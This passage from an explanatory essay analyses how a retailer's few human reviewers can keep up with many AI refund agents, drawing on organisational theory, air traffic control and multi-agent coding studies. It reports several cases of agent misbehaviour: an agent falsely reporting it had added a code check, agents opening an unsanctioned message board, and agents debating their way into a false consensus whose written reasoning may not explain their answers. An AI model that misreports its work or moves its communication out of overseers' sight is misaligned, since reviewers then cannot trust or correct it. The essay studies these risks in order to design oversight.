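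An auditor of the retailer's AI reviewer should therefore ask for the cases it missed as well as its average score. With a miss rate of 20%, the missed cases could all be small overpayments or could include every false accusation of fraud, and the auditor can tell which only by reading them. The auditor should also choose some cases at random from the full log, because a company that selects its own examples can leave out the worst.

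## Raising capacity with lateral links

Some of the 500 cases that the retailer's teams escalate each day are disputes between agents. Suppose a customer buys a toy robot and a charger, and the robot stops working. The toy team's agent blames the charger, and the electronics team's agent blames the robot. A lateral link lets the two agents decide between themselves which team pays. If 100 of the 500 cases are disputes like this and the agents settle 80 of them, the reviewers' load falls from 2,000 minutes a day to 1,680, and their utilization from 67% to 56%.

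The people who oversee agents can use lateral links too, but these save their superior's time rather than their own. When two reviewers settle a case that involves both of their product lines, the head of customer service, who manages both reviewers, doesn't have to decide it. Suppose 20 such cases arise each day and each takes two reviewers a five-minute conversation. That uses 200 minutes of the reviewers' time, or nearly 7% of their capacity. If the head could have decided each case alone in six minutes, the conversations save the head only 120 minutes. This is still worthwhile if the head is overloaded and the reviewers have time to spare.

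### From a conversation to a matrix

Galbraith lists lateral links roughly in order of the resources they require and how much uncertainty they can handle. An organization starts with the simplest and adds the others only as it needs them.

| Form | Among agents | Among the people who oversee them |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact: the two parties talk | The toy and electronics agents decide which team pays | Two reviewers discuss a case that involves both their product lines |
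| Liaison role: one member handles regular contact between two groups | One agent handles all questions between the refund teams and the warehouse's agents | One reviewer is the warehouse manager's regular contact |
| Task force: a temporary group solves one problem | Agents from several teams compare claims after a courier changes its codes, then stop | Reviewers from several product lines plan a recall |
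| Team: a permanent group handles a recurring problem | Fraud checkers from every team regularly compare suspicious claims | The people accountable for each product line meet weekly about return rules |
| Integrating role: someone coordinates full time | A neutral agent settles conflicts between other agents | A coordinator reconciles rule changes across product lines |
| Matrix: a unit answers to two superiors | A fraud checker follows instructions from its product team and from a central fraud group | A reviewer reports to both the head of toys and the head of fraud prevention |

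An integrator differs from an orchestrator, which assigns the other agents their work. Human integrators often have no formal authority over the departments they coordinate, so they have to persuade them. When the integrator is an agent, the designer has to specify which decisions it may make and set up software to carry them out.

A matrix, in which an employee reports to two managers, is harder to copy with AI agents. An employee who gets conflicting orders can bring the two managers together, but an agent with conflicting instructions may just follow one set. The designer has to decide in advance which instructions take priority or have the agent escalate every conflict, which adds to the reviewers' queue.

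### Evidence from firms and airlines

Galbraith cites Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch's comparison of three successful firms as evidence for the link between uncertainty and coordination. Integrators made up 22% of managers at the plastics firm, 17% at the food firm and none at the container firm. The plastics firm also had the highest rate of new products, and the container firm had the lowest.

A comparison of three firms is weak evidence, since two unrelated rankings of three firms would match one time in six by chance. With only one firm per industry, any other difference between plastics and containers could explain the result. And because all three firms were successful, we cannot tell from it whether a plastics firm with fewer integrators would have done worse. The comparison does illustrate how much staff time coordination can take. At the plastics firm's ratio, about two of the retailer's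 ten reviewers would coordinate full time, which would raise the team's utilization from 67% to 83%.

Jody Hoffer Gittell studied coordination among airline workers who prepare planes for departure. More supervisors per worker predicted better quality, faster turnaround of aircraft and higher productivity, because the workers coordinated better with each other. In *Engaging Co-workers in Relational Leadership*, Gittell recalls expecting to find fewer supervisors where workers coordinated well. Many management writers at the time argued that companies should remove supervisors so that frontline workers could coordinate freely.

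American Airlines averaged 33.8 frontline airport workers per supervisor, and Southwest averaged 8.7. American's supervisors had little time for anything except measuring performance, and when a flight was late, they focused on "pinning the delay" on one group. Southwest's supervisors loaded bags alongside their staff and asked what had caused a delay. The two airlines may have differed in other ways, but Gittell's *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance* (2001) also found the effect of smaller spans in survey and archival data from several sites.

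The result should apply better to the retailer's reviewers, who are people, than to its agents. A company that wants its reviewers to help each other still needs a supervisor with time to coach them. It should also be careful with individual targets, because a reviewer scored on cases closed will score lower for spending time helping a colleague. Like other spans for human teams, the figure of 8.7 does not apply to agents.

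Newer studies mostly support Gittell's theory. In *Revisiting Relational Coordination*, Bolton, Logan and Gittell (2021) reviewed 233 studies of how shared goals, shared knowledge and mutual respect help people coordinate, and counted how many findings fitted the theory.

| Practice expected to improve coordination | Findings | Share that fitted the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Shared meetings | 25 | 92% |
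| Supportive leadership, including small spans | 22 | 81% |
| Liaison roles | 14 | 71% |

These percentages do not measure how large the effects were, and one of the people who reviewed the studies also developed the theory. Liaison roles have the most mixed record. In one study, primary care staff coordinated less well in clinics that had a care coordinator, and in another, liaisons achieved more where coordination was already good. A retailer could therefore try a shared meeting before it appoints a liaison. A half-hour weekly meeting for ten reviewers takes 2% of their capacity.

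### Agents that change the same code

The best recent evidence on agents comes from programming, where tests can check whether two agents' work fits together. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents separate requests from different people. In the "contradictory" tasks, both requests required changes to the same code. For example, one user wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants the option of descending order. Both agents rewrite the same line, and each version works alone, but a correct solution has to support both features.

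The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.8. Cost is the amount of text the model processed and produced, weighted by price and relative to one agent that has both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 |
| Two agents at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 1.14 |
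| Two agents at once, free to send messages | 20% | 1.42 |
| Two agents at once, with messages and each other's requests | 56% | 2.74 |

A message channel alone helped little. The best version, in which agents had private inboxes and instructions to agree on each change before continuing, reached 32% at 2.23 times the cost. The same large gap between one agent and two working at once appeared with six combinations of open models and agent software.

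In 88% of conversations about contradictory tasks, the agents identified the code in dispute, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement. But recipients left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before they started editing. Some pairs agreed on a sound design and still failed, for instance because each agent left the other to combine the code.

Naming an owner seems to help. When the agents knew each other's requests, 85% of pairs assigned one agent to the disputed code. Pairs that did so succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. Some of this difference may arise because agents can agree on an owner more easily when the task is easy.

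In an earlier experiment with older models, *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that messages between agents reduced editing conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on these messages. They could agree on who would edit which lines, but not always on what the code should do. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the combined program and the agent's partner had no way to verify the claim. In a small test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

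Both studies used tasks chosen to create conflicts, so they do not measure how often agents conflict in ordinary work. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that two agents' changes can combine without any visible conflict and still fail. An agent that contacts its partner only after a conflict warning would miss such failures.

Warnings can also come too late. In nine scripted scenarios in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), a system that warned agents about collisions succeeded in four, and one that scheduled the work to avoid collisions succeeded in all nine. When agents worked at the same time, the warning arrived after the edit. So if the retailer can predict that two agents will need the same customer record, it should have them take turns instead of relying on them to negotiate.

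Coordination adds work even when it helps. It increased the number of turns by 285% in Kim and colleagues' centralized teams and by 515% in their hybrid teams, and each message lengthens the record that a person may have to read later.

### A neutral agent that settles conflicts

The coding company Cursor changed its view on whether agents should settle their own conflicts. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes Cursor's experiments with hundreds of agents on one project. When agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, twenty of them did about as much work as two or three. They also avoided hard tasks, because no agent was responsible for them. Cursor then had some agents plan and others do the work. Cursor also tried using an integrator to resolve conflicts, but dropped it because the integrator created more bottlenecks than it solved and the workers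 could handle conflicts themselves.

Later in 2026, Cursor reported that worker agents were bad at resolving conflicting changes. They tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. A neutral agent now resolves these conflicts. Agents also record design decisions in shared documents, so two planners are less likely to build the same thing in different ways.

Cursor tested the old and new systems by having each rebuild a database program. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the old system accumulated more than 70,000 conflicts in two hours, while the new one stayed below 1,000. Cursor had changed several things at once, including how the agents stored and divided their work, so the neutral agent may explain only part of the improvement. Cursor is also describing its own product. But the reversal suggests that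 direct contact can work on one project and fail on a busier one, as Galbraith's ladder would predict.

### When agents agree on the wrong answer

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. Companies may hope this catches errors. For oversight, the danger is false consensus, in which agents agree because they influenced each other rather than because good evidence supports their answer.

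To isolate this effect, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared debate with separate reflection, using three copies of the same model. In debate, the copies read each other's answers between rounds. In separate reflection, each copy reconsidered its own answer the same number of times without seeing the others. Across the three small open models tested, debate improved on a simple majority vote by about one percentage point at most. All three copies also agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after separate reflection, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

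Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as an effective number of voters:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. Three agents count as three voters if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where the copies had initially disagreed, they counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after separate reflection.

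Suppose three refund agents each get 10% of claims wrong. All three will be wrong on 100 of every 1,000 claims if they always make the same errors, but on only about one if their errors are independent. A rule that escalates claims only when the agents disagree would send none of these shared errors to a person.

Larger groups can spread errors too. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested debates among ten copies of one small model. Agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, and agents with the correct answer sometimes switched to a different one after reading a wrong argument. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as letting each agent correct itself, and was no more accurate. In some conditions, at least one agent often had the right answer, but the group voted for another.

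*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) similarly found that majority pressure kept agents from correcting errors independently, and that successful debates depended on overturning a wrong consensus. Using different models may help, but *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes correlated errors even in debates among agents from three vendors. Larger models may resist bad arguments better than the small ones in these studies, so a company should test the models it uses.

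Reviewers are more useful when they have different evidence. Cursor gave one reviewing agent the worker's full transcript, another only its output, and a third only the codebase. The Decoder reports that none caught everything but they were more reliable together. The retailer could give one agent the customer's photographs and another the courier's record, and have both commit to an answer before they exchange messages.

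The timing matters because debate can remove the disagreement that would have triggered an escalation. After twelve rounds, about 94% to 99% of the initially divided groups were unanimous. If the retailer escalates only the disputes that remain at the end, its queue will be short even when the agents have found no new evidence.

### Conditions for a safe link

When two agents settle a dispute, no person sees the decision unless the company arranges for it. A series of small settlements can then become a policy that nobody chose. For example, if the toy and electronics agents always split the cost of a broken robot, neither team may notice that one manufacturer's chargers are faulty.

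The retailer could use these rules for the link between the two agents:

| Condition | Rule |
|---|---|
| Defined subject | The agents may decide which team pays for a fault. They may not decide whether a customer committed fraud. |
| Limited authority | Software caps each settlement at $100 and all settlements together at $2,000 a day. |
| Readable record | Software stores each agent's first answer, the evidence, the outcome and which agent must act. |
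| Sampled review | A program picks settled cases at random for a person to judge. |
| Referral upward | A person decides if the first answers conflict and no new evidence resolves the conflict, or if the amount exceeds a limit. |

The programming experiments support giving each lateral link a narrow subject with a named owner, and having agents make promises that the other party can check. An agent that reports "I have charged the refund to the toy budget" should include a payment number that software can look up. The channel also needs limits, because agents may use it for other purposes or open one of their own, as OpenAI's agents did with their unsanctioned message board in July 2026.

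The record should contain evidence and actions as well as the agents' explanations. When agents were about to change their answers after a debate, Batra and colleagues interrupted them before they had written any reasoning. In about half to two-thirds of these cases, depending on the model, the agent already favoured the answer it would eventually give. Its written argument may therefore not explain why it changed its answer.

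A record that helps people can also mislead agents. In Mediratta and colleagues' experiments, agents working in turns overwrote their partner's work in 30% of handoffs when they could see the editing history and in 15% when they could not. They often treated the partner's edits as failed attempts at their own task. The retailer can keep the full history for its reviewers and give the agents only the current state of the case and the name of its owner.

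None of these experiments tested sampled review or limits on what agents may settle, so the case for both rests on reasoning. Checking 8 of the 80 settled disputes each day takes reviewers 32 minutes and covers 40 cases in a five-day week. If 5% of settlements are wrong, a week's sample has an 87% chance of including at least one error, but the chance falls to 33% if 1% are wrong. The retailer should therefore check every settlement for the first few weeks, even though the link saves no review time during that period.

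Once the retailer moves to the smaller sample, the link saves 288 minutes a day. If each wrong settlement takes 40 minutes to repair, that saving disappears when the agents' error rate is 9 percentage points higher than the reviewers' would have been. The retailer can estimate the difference by sending some disputes straight to reviewers and comparing the share of decisions in each group that later need correction.

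Two reviewers who share a case can also talk each other into a mistake. Each could write down a decision before they discuss the case, and if they still disagree afterward, they could refer it to the head of customer service. The studies of coordination among workers did not test this precaution, but it takes little time and leaves a record of who changed their mind.

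## Choosing and combining the strategies

A retailer whose ten reviewers are at 160% utilization probably can't pay for every remedy at once, so it has to choose where to start. Slack, self-contained units, information systems and lateral links are hard to rank because most of the evidence on them comes from separate studies with different measures. However, one study of factories compared several of them directly, and air traffic control uses all four to handle the same kind of overload.

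### A comparison in 164 factories

In *Information-processing alternatives for coping with manufacturing environment complexity* (1999), Flynn and Flynn applied Galbraith's model to 164 manufacturing plants. They found that the complexity of a plant's environment was related to all five of their measures of performance. They then tested which of Galbraith's strategies changed that relationship, using a method called moderated regression. In its simplest form, the equation is

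performance = a + b × complexity + c × strategy + d × (complexity × strategy).

The number b is the effect of complexity in a plant that doesn't use the strategy, and d is how much the strategy changes that effect. If complexity lowers performance, a positive d means the strategy counteracts that loss.

| Alternative | Did it change the effect of complexity? |
|---|---|
| Self-contained tasks | Yes |
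| Lateral relations | Yes |
| Less diversity in manufacturing, suppliers and goals | Yes |
| Less diversity in labour and customers | No |
| Investment in information systems | No |

The third row corresponds to changing the environment, the fifth strategy that Galbraith thought probable. Particularly effective practices included training employees for several jobs, designing simpler products with fewer parts, and coordinating decisions. Blanket purchase orders, which cover many deliveries under one agreement, also helped. The retailer could similarly agree with its courier on a standard payment for lost parcels, so nobody has to negotiate each one. Just-in-time practices, which keep stocks low, were effective too, and this counts against using spare inventory as slack.

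The result for information systems does not prove that they were useless. A system that helped every plant equally would raise c and leave d at zero. Plants may also have bought systems because they were already struggling, and factory software from the 1990s had little in common with a screen that gathers the evidence for a refund. The study also measured plant performance, not the time managers spent on exceptions. Flynn and Flynn give the retailer a reason to remove dependencies before buying software to track them, but little guidance on how much a particular tool would save.

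The best channel may also depend on the type of exception. In *Contingency Theories of Order Management, Capacity Planning, and Exception Processing*, Tenhiälä (2009) studied 163 machinery manufacturing processes and concluded that, among formal ways to report exceptions, only automated ones work for urgent problems and only personal ones, such as meetings, work for ambiguous problems. The retailer might use an automatic alert when the courier's tracking system fails, and a conversation when reviewers disagree about whether a loud toy is defective.

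### How air traffic control uses all four

Air traffic control divides airspace into sectors, each with a small team of controllers who keep the aircraft apart. The controllers' workload limits the traffic. The required distances between aircraft would allow much more traffic than one team can handle (Welch, Andrews and colleagues, 2007, *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*). Controllers are in a similar position to the retailer's reviewers, because pilots fly their own aircraft but need a decision from somebody who can see the other aircraft.

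| Strategy | In air traffic control | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | Flow limits keep some aircraft out of a busy sector | Flights are late |
| Self-contained units | Arrivals and departures use separate routes, and managers split busy sectors | Smaller sectors need more controllers and more coordination |
| Information systems | Displays and software help controllers notice conflicts | New equipment takes long to introduce |
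| Lateral links | Controllers in neighbouring sectors agree on how aircraft will cross the boundary | Coordination takes time from other work |

These responses also differ in how quickly they work. According to SKYbrary's *ATM Sector Management* (2025), an entry in an online aviation safety reference, new equipment cannot help with today's traffic, and new routes usually require advance notice. Supervisors can open and merge sectors as traffic changes during the day. Flow limits are normally used only when the other options have run out.

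The retailer has a similar range of options. It can pause agents within minutes, but redrawing team boundaries may take weeks and building a reliable tool may take months. It could therefore start with slack and reduce it as the slower remedies take effect. Pausing an agent is also much less disruptive than holding an aircraft full of passengers, so the retailer has less reason to leave pausing until last.

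Extra people should also start before the workload peaks. An air traffic control centre might open a new sector when it expects traffic to exceed 90% of capacity. The new team should start 10 to 20 minutes before the peak, because it needs to learn the situation from controllers who are about to become very busy. For the same reason, the retailer should call in extra reviewers when it forecasts a surge, before a queue forms. But if too many sectors are open, controllers may go hours without a break, and people make more lapses when they have too little to do.

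Some air traffic control centres combine a lateral link with an information system. A sector usually has one controller for immediate instructions and another for planning. Under multi-sector planning, which Europe's ATM Master Plan describes, one planner serves several sectors using better coordination tools. Three sectors that share a planner need four controllers instead of six. SESAR JU, a European partnership for air traffic research, lists Italy, Norway and Poland among the countries that have adopted this arrangement. It claims that the arrangement improves safety and capacity, but it is describing its own product.

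### Where smaller sectors stop helping

Splitting a sector gives each team fewer aircraft to watch, but it also adds a second team, so the benefit comes partly from extra staff. Separate routes for arrivals and departures are a purer example of decoupling, because they reduce crossing paths without adding controllers.

Welch and colleagues estimate the share of time that a team is busy as

busy share = background + h × N/T + r × N/P + k × N²/Q.

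N is the number of aircraft in the sector, T the average time each spends there, P the interval between routine checks on an aircraft, and Q the sector's volume. The h term covers accepting an aircraft and learning its plan, the r term covers routine checks, and the k term covers possible conflicts between aircraft. Conflict work grows with the square of N because any aircraft can come too close to any other.

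If managers split a sector in two across the direction of traffic, each half contains half as many aircraft, and each aircraft crosses it in half the time. N/T is therefore unchanged, and each new team has as many handoffs as the old team did. Routine checks and conflict work fall by half for each team, but total handoffs double.

In the model, a sector's capacity grows roughly with the square root of its volume. If a sector is split into equal halves, each half can therefore handle about 71% as many aircraft as the original. Doubling the number of teams this way raises total capacity by only about 41%. SKYbrary's *Sectorisation* also warns that adding a sector does not guarantee a total equal to the sum of the separate capacities, because traffic direction and coordination also affect capacity.

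Eventually, a split can add more coordination work than it saves. Mogford (1995), in a literature review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, cites a warning that this happens as air traffic sectors get smaller. *ATM Sector Management* suggests that a sector with less than about five minutes of flight time is inefficient with current equipment.

The retailer can apply the same test to its teams. If dividing the toy team in two would prevent 30 escalations a day but send 50 new cross-team questions to a person, at 4 minutes each, the division would save 120 minutes of human time and add 200. The retailer should divide its agents only when doing so saves more time than it adds. It has less need to divide its reviewers, because refund cases are mostly separate and any free reviewer can take the next one, whereas an air traffic controller has to follow all the aircraft in a sector at the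 same time.

Air traffic controllers also reach their limit before they are busy all the time. In simulation experiments that Welch and colleagues cite, controllers considered a sector full when tasks took up 80% of their time, and another estimate was closer to 70%. Refund reviewers may be able to work closer to their limit than controllers, because a missed conflict between aircraft can be fatal within minutes. Still, these figures come from people rather than a queueing formula, and they support a target well below 100%.

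### Finding the work worth speeding up

Before buying a tool, a company needs to know which part of the work takes the most time. Successive versions of the sector model show how easily an estimate can go wrong. In the 2007 version, which used a handoff time of 15 seconds, conflicts took the most time in sectors with an ideal traffic flow. In *Applications of a Macroscopic Model for En Route Sector Capacity*, Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2008) raised the handoff time to 28 seconds and set the time for routine checks to zero. Handoffs then took the most time in all but very small sectors, so tools for handoffs looked valuable.

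In *En Route Sector Capacity Model*, Welch (2015) fitted a later version of the model to peak traffic across the United States. The estimated time for a handoff fell to about 3 seconds, and routine work such as monitoring and spacing aircraft became the largest part of the workload. Welch concluded that tools for routine work and conflicts would help more than tools for handoffs.

All three versions inferred these times by fitting a formula to peak traffic counts, and different combinations of times can fit the same counts almost equally well. Every version still found that conflict work dominated in very small sectors. The 2008 paper notes that this contradicts the usual view that coordination is the main barrier to smaller sectors.

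The retailer can avoid the ambiguity by timing directly how long reviewers spend finding evidence and how long they spend judging it.

### The four strategies on the same overload

The following table applies each strategy separately to the retailer's original overload, in which 200 agents create 4,800 minutes of review work a day and ten reviewers have 3,000 minutes available. The size of each effect is an assumption.

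| Change | Minutes of review a day | Utilization | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 × 6 × 4 = 4,800 | 160% | The backlog grows every day |
| Slack: run 120 agents instead of 200 | 120 × 6 × 4 = 2,880 | 96% | 40% of output |
| Self-contained teams: 4 escalations per agent instead of 6 | 200 × 4 × 4 = 3,200 | 107% | Duplicate tools and cross-team oversight |
| Information system: 2.5 minutes per review instead of 4 | 200 × 6 × 2.5 = 3,000 | 100% | Building the tool and checking its accuracy |
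| Lateral links: agents settle a third of cases, and people audit a tenth of those | (800 + 40) × 4 = 3,360 | 112% | More messages, and settlements that nobody checks |
| Self-contained teams and information system together | 200 × 4 × 2.5 = 2,000 | 67% | Both sets of costs |

Slack is the only single strategy that brings utilization below 100%, to 96%, but it gives up 40% of the agents' output. A case would still wait almost 9 minutes on average before a reviewer opened it. The information system brings utilization to 100%, which is not enough because it leaves the reviewers no spare time.

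Combining self-contained teams with the information system cuts the average wait to about 8 seconds and keeps all 200 agents working. The retailer would need 24 reviewers instead of ten to reach 67% by hiring alone, so it can compare the cost of the two projects with the cost of 14 more employees.

The success of the combination depends heavily on the assumed effect of each project. If each achieves only half of that effect, agents still escalate 5 cases a day and reviews take 3.25 minutes. Utilization is then 108%, so the queue keeps growing. The retailer should therefore keep some agents paused until it has measured the results.

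The reduction in load also depends on which cases disappear. Self-contained teams mainly prevent questions about shared budgets and priorities, which a reviewer may be able to answer quickly. Suppose the 400 cases they remove would have taken only 2 minutes each. The remaining 800 then take 5 minutes on average, and utilization falls to 133% instead of 107%. If the new screen still saves 1.5 minutes per case, the two projects together reduce utilization to 93% instead of 67%.

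### Gains that multiply and gains that overlap

Self-contained teams reduce the number of cases, and the information system reduces the time for each case, so their effects multiply. In the table's example, one reviewer could originally oversee 12.5 agents. Fewer escalations alone raise this by 50%, to almost 19, and faster reviews alone by 60%, to 20. Together they raise it by 140%, to 30, which is more than the sum of the separate gains.

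Air traffic control shows a similar pattern. In the 2008 model, halving conflict work raised the total capacity of the sectors by 17%, and halving handoff work raised it by 32%. Halving both raised it by 67%, more than the 49% sum of the separate gains. Welch and colleagues attribute the difference to conflicts increasing with the square of the number of aircraft. The percentages depend on the 2008 estimate of handoff time, which the 2015 model greatly reduced.

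Self-contained teams and lateral links may remove the same cases. Suppose two agents argue over a shared refund budget. Separate budgets would prevent the argument, and a lateral link would let the agents settle it themselves, but using both would still avoid only one escalation. In the retailer example, teams alone remove 400 cases a day and lateral links alone settle 400, so using both may remove fewer than 800.

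| Disputes that self-contained teams already prevent | Cases left for lateral links to settle | Utilization with both strategies |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 400 | 400 | 59% |
| 200 | 200 | 83% |
| All 400 | 0 | 107% |

In the last row, the retailer pays for lateral links and gains nothing. To estimate the overlap beforehand, it can take a random sample of past escalations and note which strategies would have prevented each one. A case that either strategy would have prevented should count only once.

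This favours forming the teams first. The retailer can then see which disputes remain and build a link only for those. Flynn and Flynn found that both strategies helped, but they did not report how much one adds to the other.

Slack combines well with the other strategies because the retailer needs less of it as they take effect. With the original escalation rate and review times, the retailer would have to cut the number of agents to 112 to reach 90% utilization, and would lose 44% of its output. Once self-contained teams reduce escalations to 4 per agent, it can run 168 agents at about the same utilization and lose only 16% of its output.

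The retailer also has to decide where to keep its spare capacity. Tenhiälä describes bottleneck control, in which a factory keeps spare capacity in its cheaper units so that the most expensive unit sets the pace. For the retailer, an hour of a reviewer's time costs more than an idle agent, so it can keep plenty of agents available but start new work only as fast as reviewers can handle the exceptions. That pace should still leave reviewers enough free time to absorb a surge.

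Longer deadlines have a drawback in this combination because, as Tenhiälä notes, the longer a job takes, the more time there is for exceptions to occur. A customer whose refund takes ten days may change address, dispute the card charge or write three more times. The retailer should extend a deadline when the agents are waiting for something useful, such as the courier's answer, and otherwise close claims quickly.

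### When the load keeps growing

A utilization of 67% may not last. Naito argues that if the load grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity stays fixed or grows by a constant amount, the load will eventually exceed capacity. With fixed capacity, the time until this happens is

years until overload = ln(capacity / load) / ln(1 + growth).

This follows from setting load × (1 + growth)^years equal to capacity and solving for the years. At 67% utilization, capacity is 1.5 times the load. If the load doubles every year, it reaches capacity after ln(1.5) / ln(2) = 0.58 years, or about seven months. Waits become long earlier, since utilization passes 90% after about five months. After 15 months, utilization is back at the original 160%.

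| Yearly growth of the load | Time from 67% to 100% utilization | Time gained by doubling the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 months | 1 year |
| 50% | 1 year | 1.7 years |
| 25% | 1.8 years | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 4.3 years | 7.3 years |

More reviewers, a faster screen and a single reorganization all change the ratio of capacity to load. The formula takes the logarithm of this ratio, so each doubling of capacity adds the same amount of time before load exceeds capacity, but requires twice as many new reviewers as the previous doubling. If the load doubles annually, going from 10 reviewers to 20 adds a year, and going from 20 to 40 adds another.

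Steady hiring helps only a little. If the retailer adds three reviewers a year to its original ten, they become overloaded after about 11 months instead of seven. Slower growth helps more. At 10% a year, even a one-off improvement lasts long enough for the retailer to plan the next one.

### Whether Naito's premises hold for a company

The formula is correct, but its conclusion depends on whether the load grows this way. Naito limits the argument to fields where errors can do severe harm, no mechanical check can establish that an output is correct, people or organizations are accountable for errors, and anyone can submit work. Patent offices meet these conditions. Naito excludes a hospital where a fixed staff uses AI for diagnosis, because the hospital controls its caseload and better supervision may keep pace.

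The argument doesn't apply to the retailer either, as long as it controls how many agents it runs. With self-contained teams and the faster screen, each agent needs 10 minutes of review a day. The retailer can run up to 240 agents and stay within 80% utilization, or 2,400 minutes of review a day. The load keeps doubling only if managers add agents beyond that number.

The retailer has less control over its customers. If they start using their own AI agents to file claims, a complaint that once took 20 minutes to write might take seconds. Much like a patent office, the retailer could then face claimants whose number it doesn't control, and it might have to answer every claim by a deadline. This is an inference from Naito's argument that AI removes a natural limit on the volume of submissions by making them easy to write. A company should therefore track growth in incoming claims separately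 from growth in its own agents.

A limit on the number of agents could also fail to limit the load. Naito warns that when an institution restricts the number of submissions, applicants may put more into each one. Similarly, managers with a fixed number of agents may give each one more tasks or riskier ones. The limit should therefore apply to review minutes. If the electronics team has 240 minutes of review a day, it can use them for 24 agents that need 10 minutes each or 12 that need 20.

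Naito's simulation compared better supervision alone with approaches that also limited submissions, across 100,000 combinations of assumed growth rates and other conditions. When review time per item stayed constant, the approaches with a limit kept the load within capacity for all 30 simulated years, while better supervision alone failed to do so in 94.5% of cases. When review time per item also grew, limiting submissions only postponed overload. These results depend on the assumed ranges and do not predict outcomes in any real institution.

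Capacity might also grow by a percentage each year instead of a fixed amount. Naito accepts that reviewers are never overloaded if capacity grows at least as fast as the load, but considers this unrealistic for trained human reviewers. Better tools could increase capacity in the same way without more people. If the number of agents doubles every year, the retailer would have to halve the review time per agent every year to keep up, from 10 minutes to 5 and then to 2.5.

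The floor in Farach's model would eventually stop this. If each agent still needed 6 minutes a day of human decisions, ten reviewers could oversee at most 500 agents. If the retailer started with 200 agents and doubled the number every year, it would reach that limit after about 16 months.

AI reviewers could raise capacity much faster than hiring. Naito objects that the problem returns because a person must still verify the AI reviewer. But this checking need not grow with the number of decisions, because a sample of 299 cases can reveal a 1% error rate whether the AI reviewer judged 10,000 cases or a million. Naito's formula assumes that every output needs its own human review, but the retailer can drop that assumption for small refunds.

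A retailer cannot drop the assumption for errors it must prevent in every case, such as false accusations of fraud, because checking a sample measures how often errors happen but doesn't stop the ones outside the sample. The total number of errors can also rise as the error rate falls. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by 50%. A retailer that adds agents should therefore limit total harm as well as the error rate.

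### What to try first

The best starting point depends on how uncertain the work is, how much the agents depend on each other, whether a mistake can be undone, and how fast the load is growing. When these factors conflict, the retailer should put reversibility first, because a slow answer usually does less damage than an irreversible mistake. Suppose the toy and electronics agents disagree about a $600 refund. The dispute alone would call for a lateral link, but the payment is hard to recover, so the software should hold it until a person decides.

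The last column separates recommendations that rest on evidence from those that rest on reasoning or calculation.

| | Situation | Try first | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Agents lack a fact that another system holds | An information system that gives agents the fact directly | Evidence from manufacturing firms, untested with refund agents |
| Uncertainty | The problem is urgent and its meaning is clear | An automatic alert to a reviewer | Evidence from manufacturing processes |
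| Uncertainty | People disagree about what the facts mean | A conversation between reviewers | Evidence from manufacturing processes |
| Interdependence | Agents compete for a budget or tool that the company can divide | Self-contained teams | Evidence from factories, reasoning for agents |
| Interdependence | Each step needs the result of the one before | One agent for the whole task, or agents that take turns | Evidence from tests on AI agents |
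| Interdependence | Separate teams still have disputes | A lateral link with a named owner, spending limits and sampled review | Evidence for links in factories and for owners among coding agents, reasoning for the limits and sampling |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the action, and a mistake would be costly | A hold until a person decides, with fewer agents if the queue grows | Evidence that patent examiners with less time approve more, reasoning for the hold |
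| Reversibility | The company can easily undo the action | Staged changes and one later review of many actions | Evidence that staging stops risky actions by agents, reasoning for the saving in human time |
| Growth | The load has peaks, but reviewers can handle the average | Slack, including work that can wait and reviewers on call | Evidence from hospitals, and queueing theory |
| Growth | The load is steady but always above capacity | Self-contained teams and faster reviews, with some agents paused until both work | Calculation from assumed effects |
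| Growth | The load grows faster than capacity | A limit on the review minutes that each team's agents may use | Calculation, untested in companies |

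## Testing whether oversight still works

Reviewers can start missing more errors without any alarming change in a company's figures. Suppose the retailer's reviewers decide 500 cases a day, and the agents' proposals are wrong in 25 of them. If the reviewers catch 80% of these errors, they reject 20 proposals and approve 96% of all cases. If they become overloaded and catch only 40%, they reject 10 and approve 98%. The queue moves faster, and the number of recorded errors halves because the retailer can count only the errors that somebody notices. A manager could easily conclude that the agents had improved.

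Asking reviewers whether they are keeping up is a weak test, because they may not notice the change either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed a check, or code with a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily found faults after a visible failure, but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some examined the code, but with generic checks that revealed nothing about the defect.

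More accurate agents can also make the remaining errors harder to find because, as Naito notes, people disproportionately miss rare errors.

### Six tests and their blind spots

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Queue age and time per decision | Backlogs and hurried reviews | Reviewers who take their time but check the wrong things |
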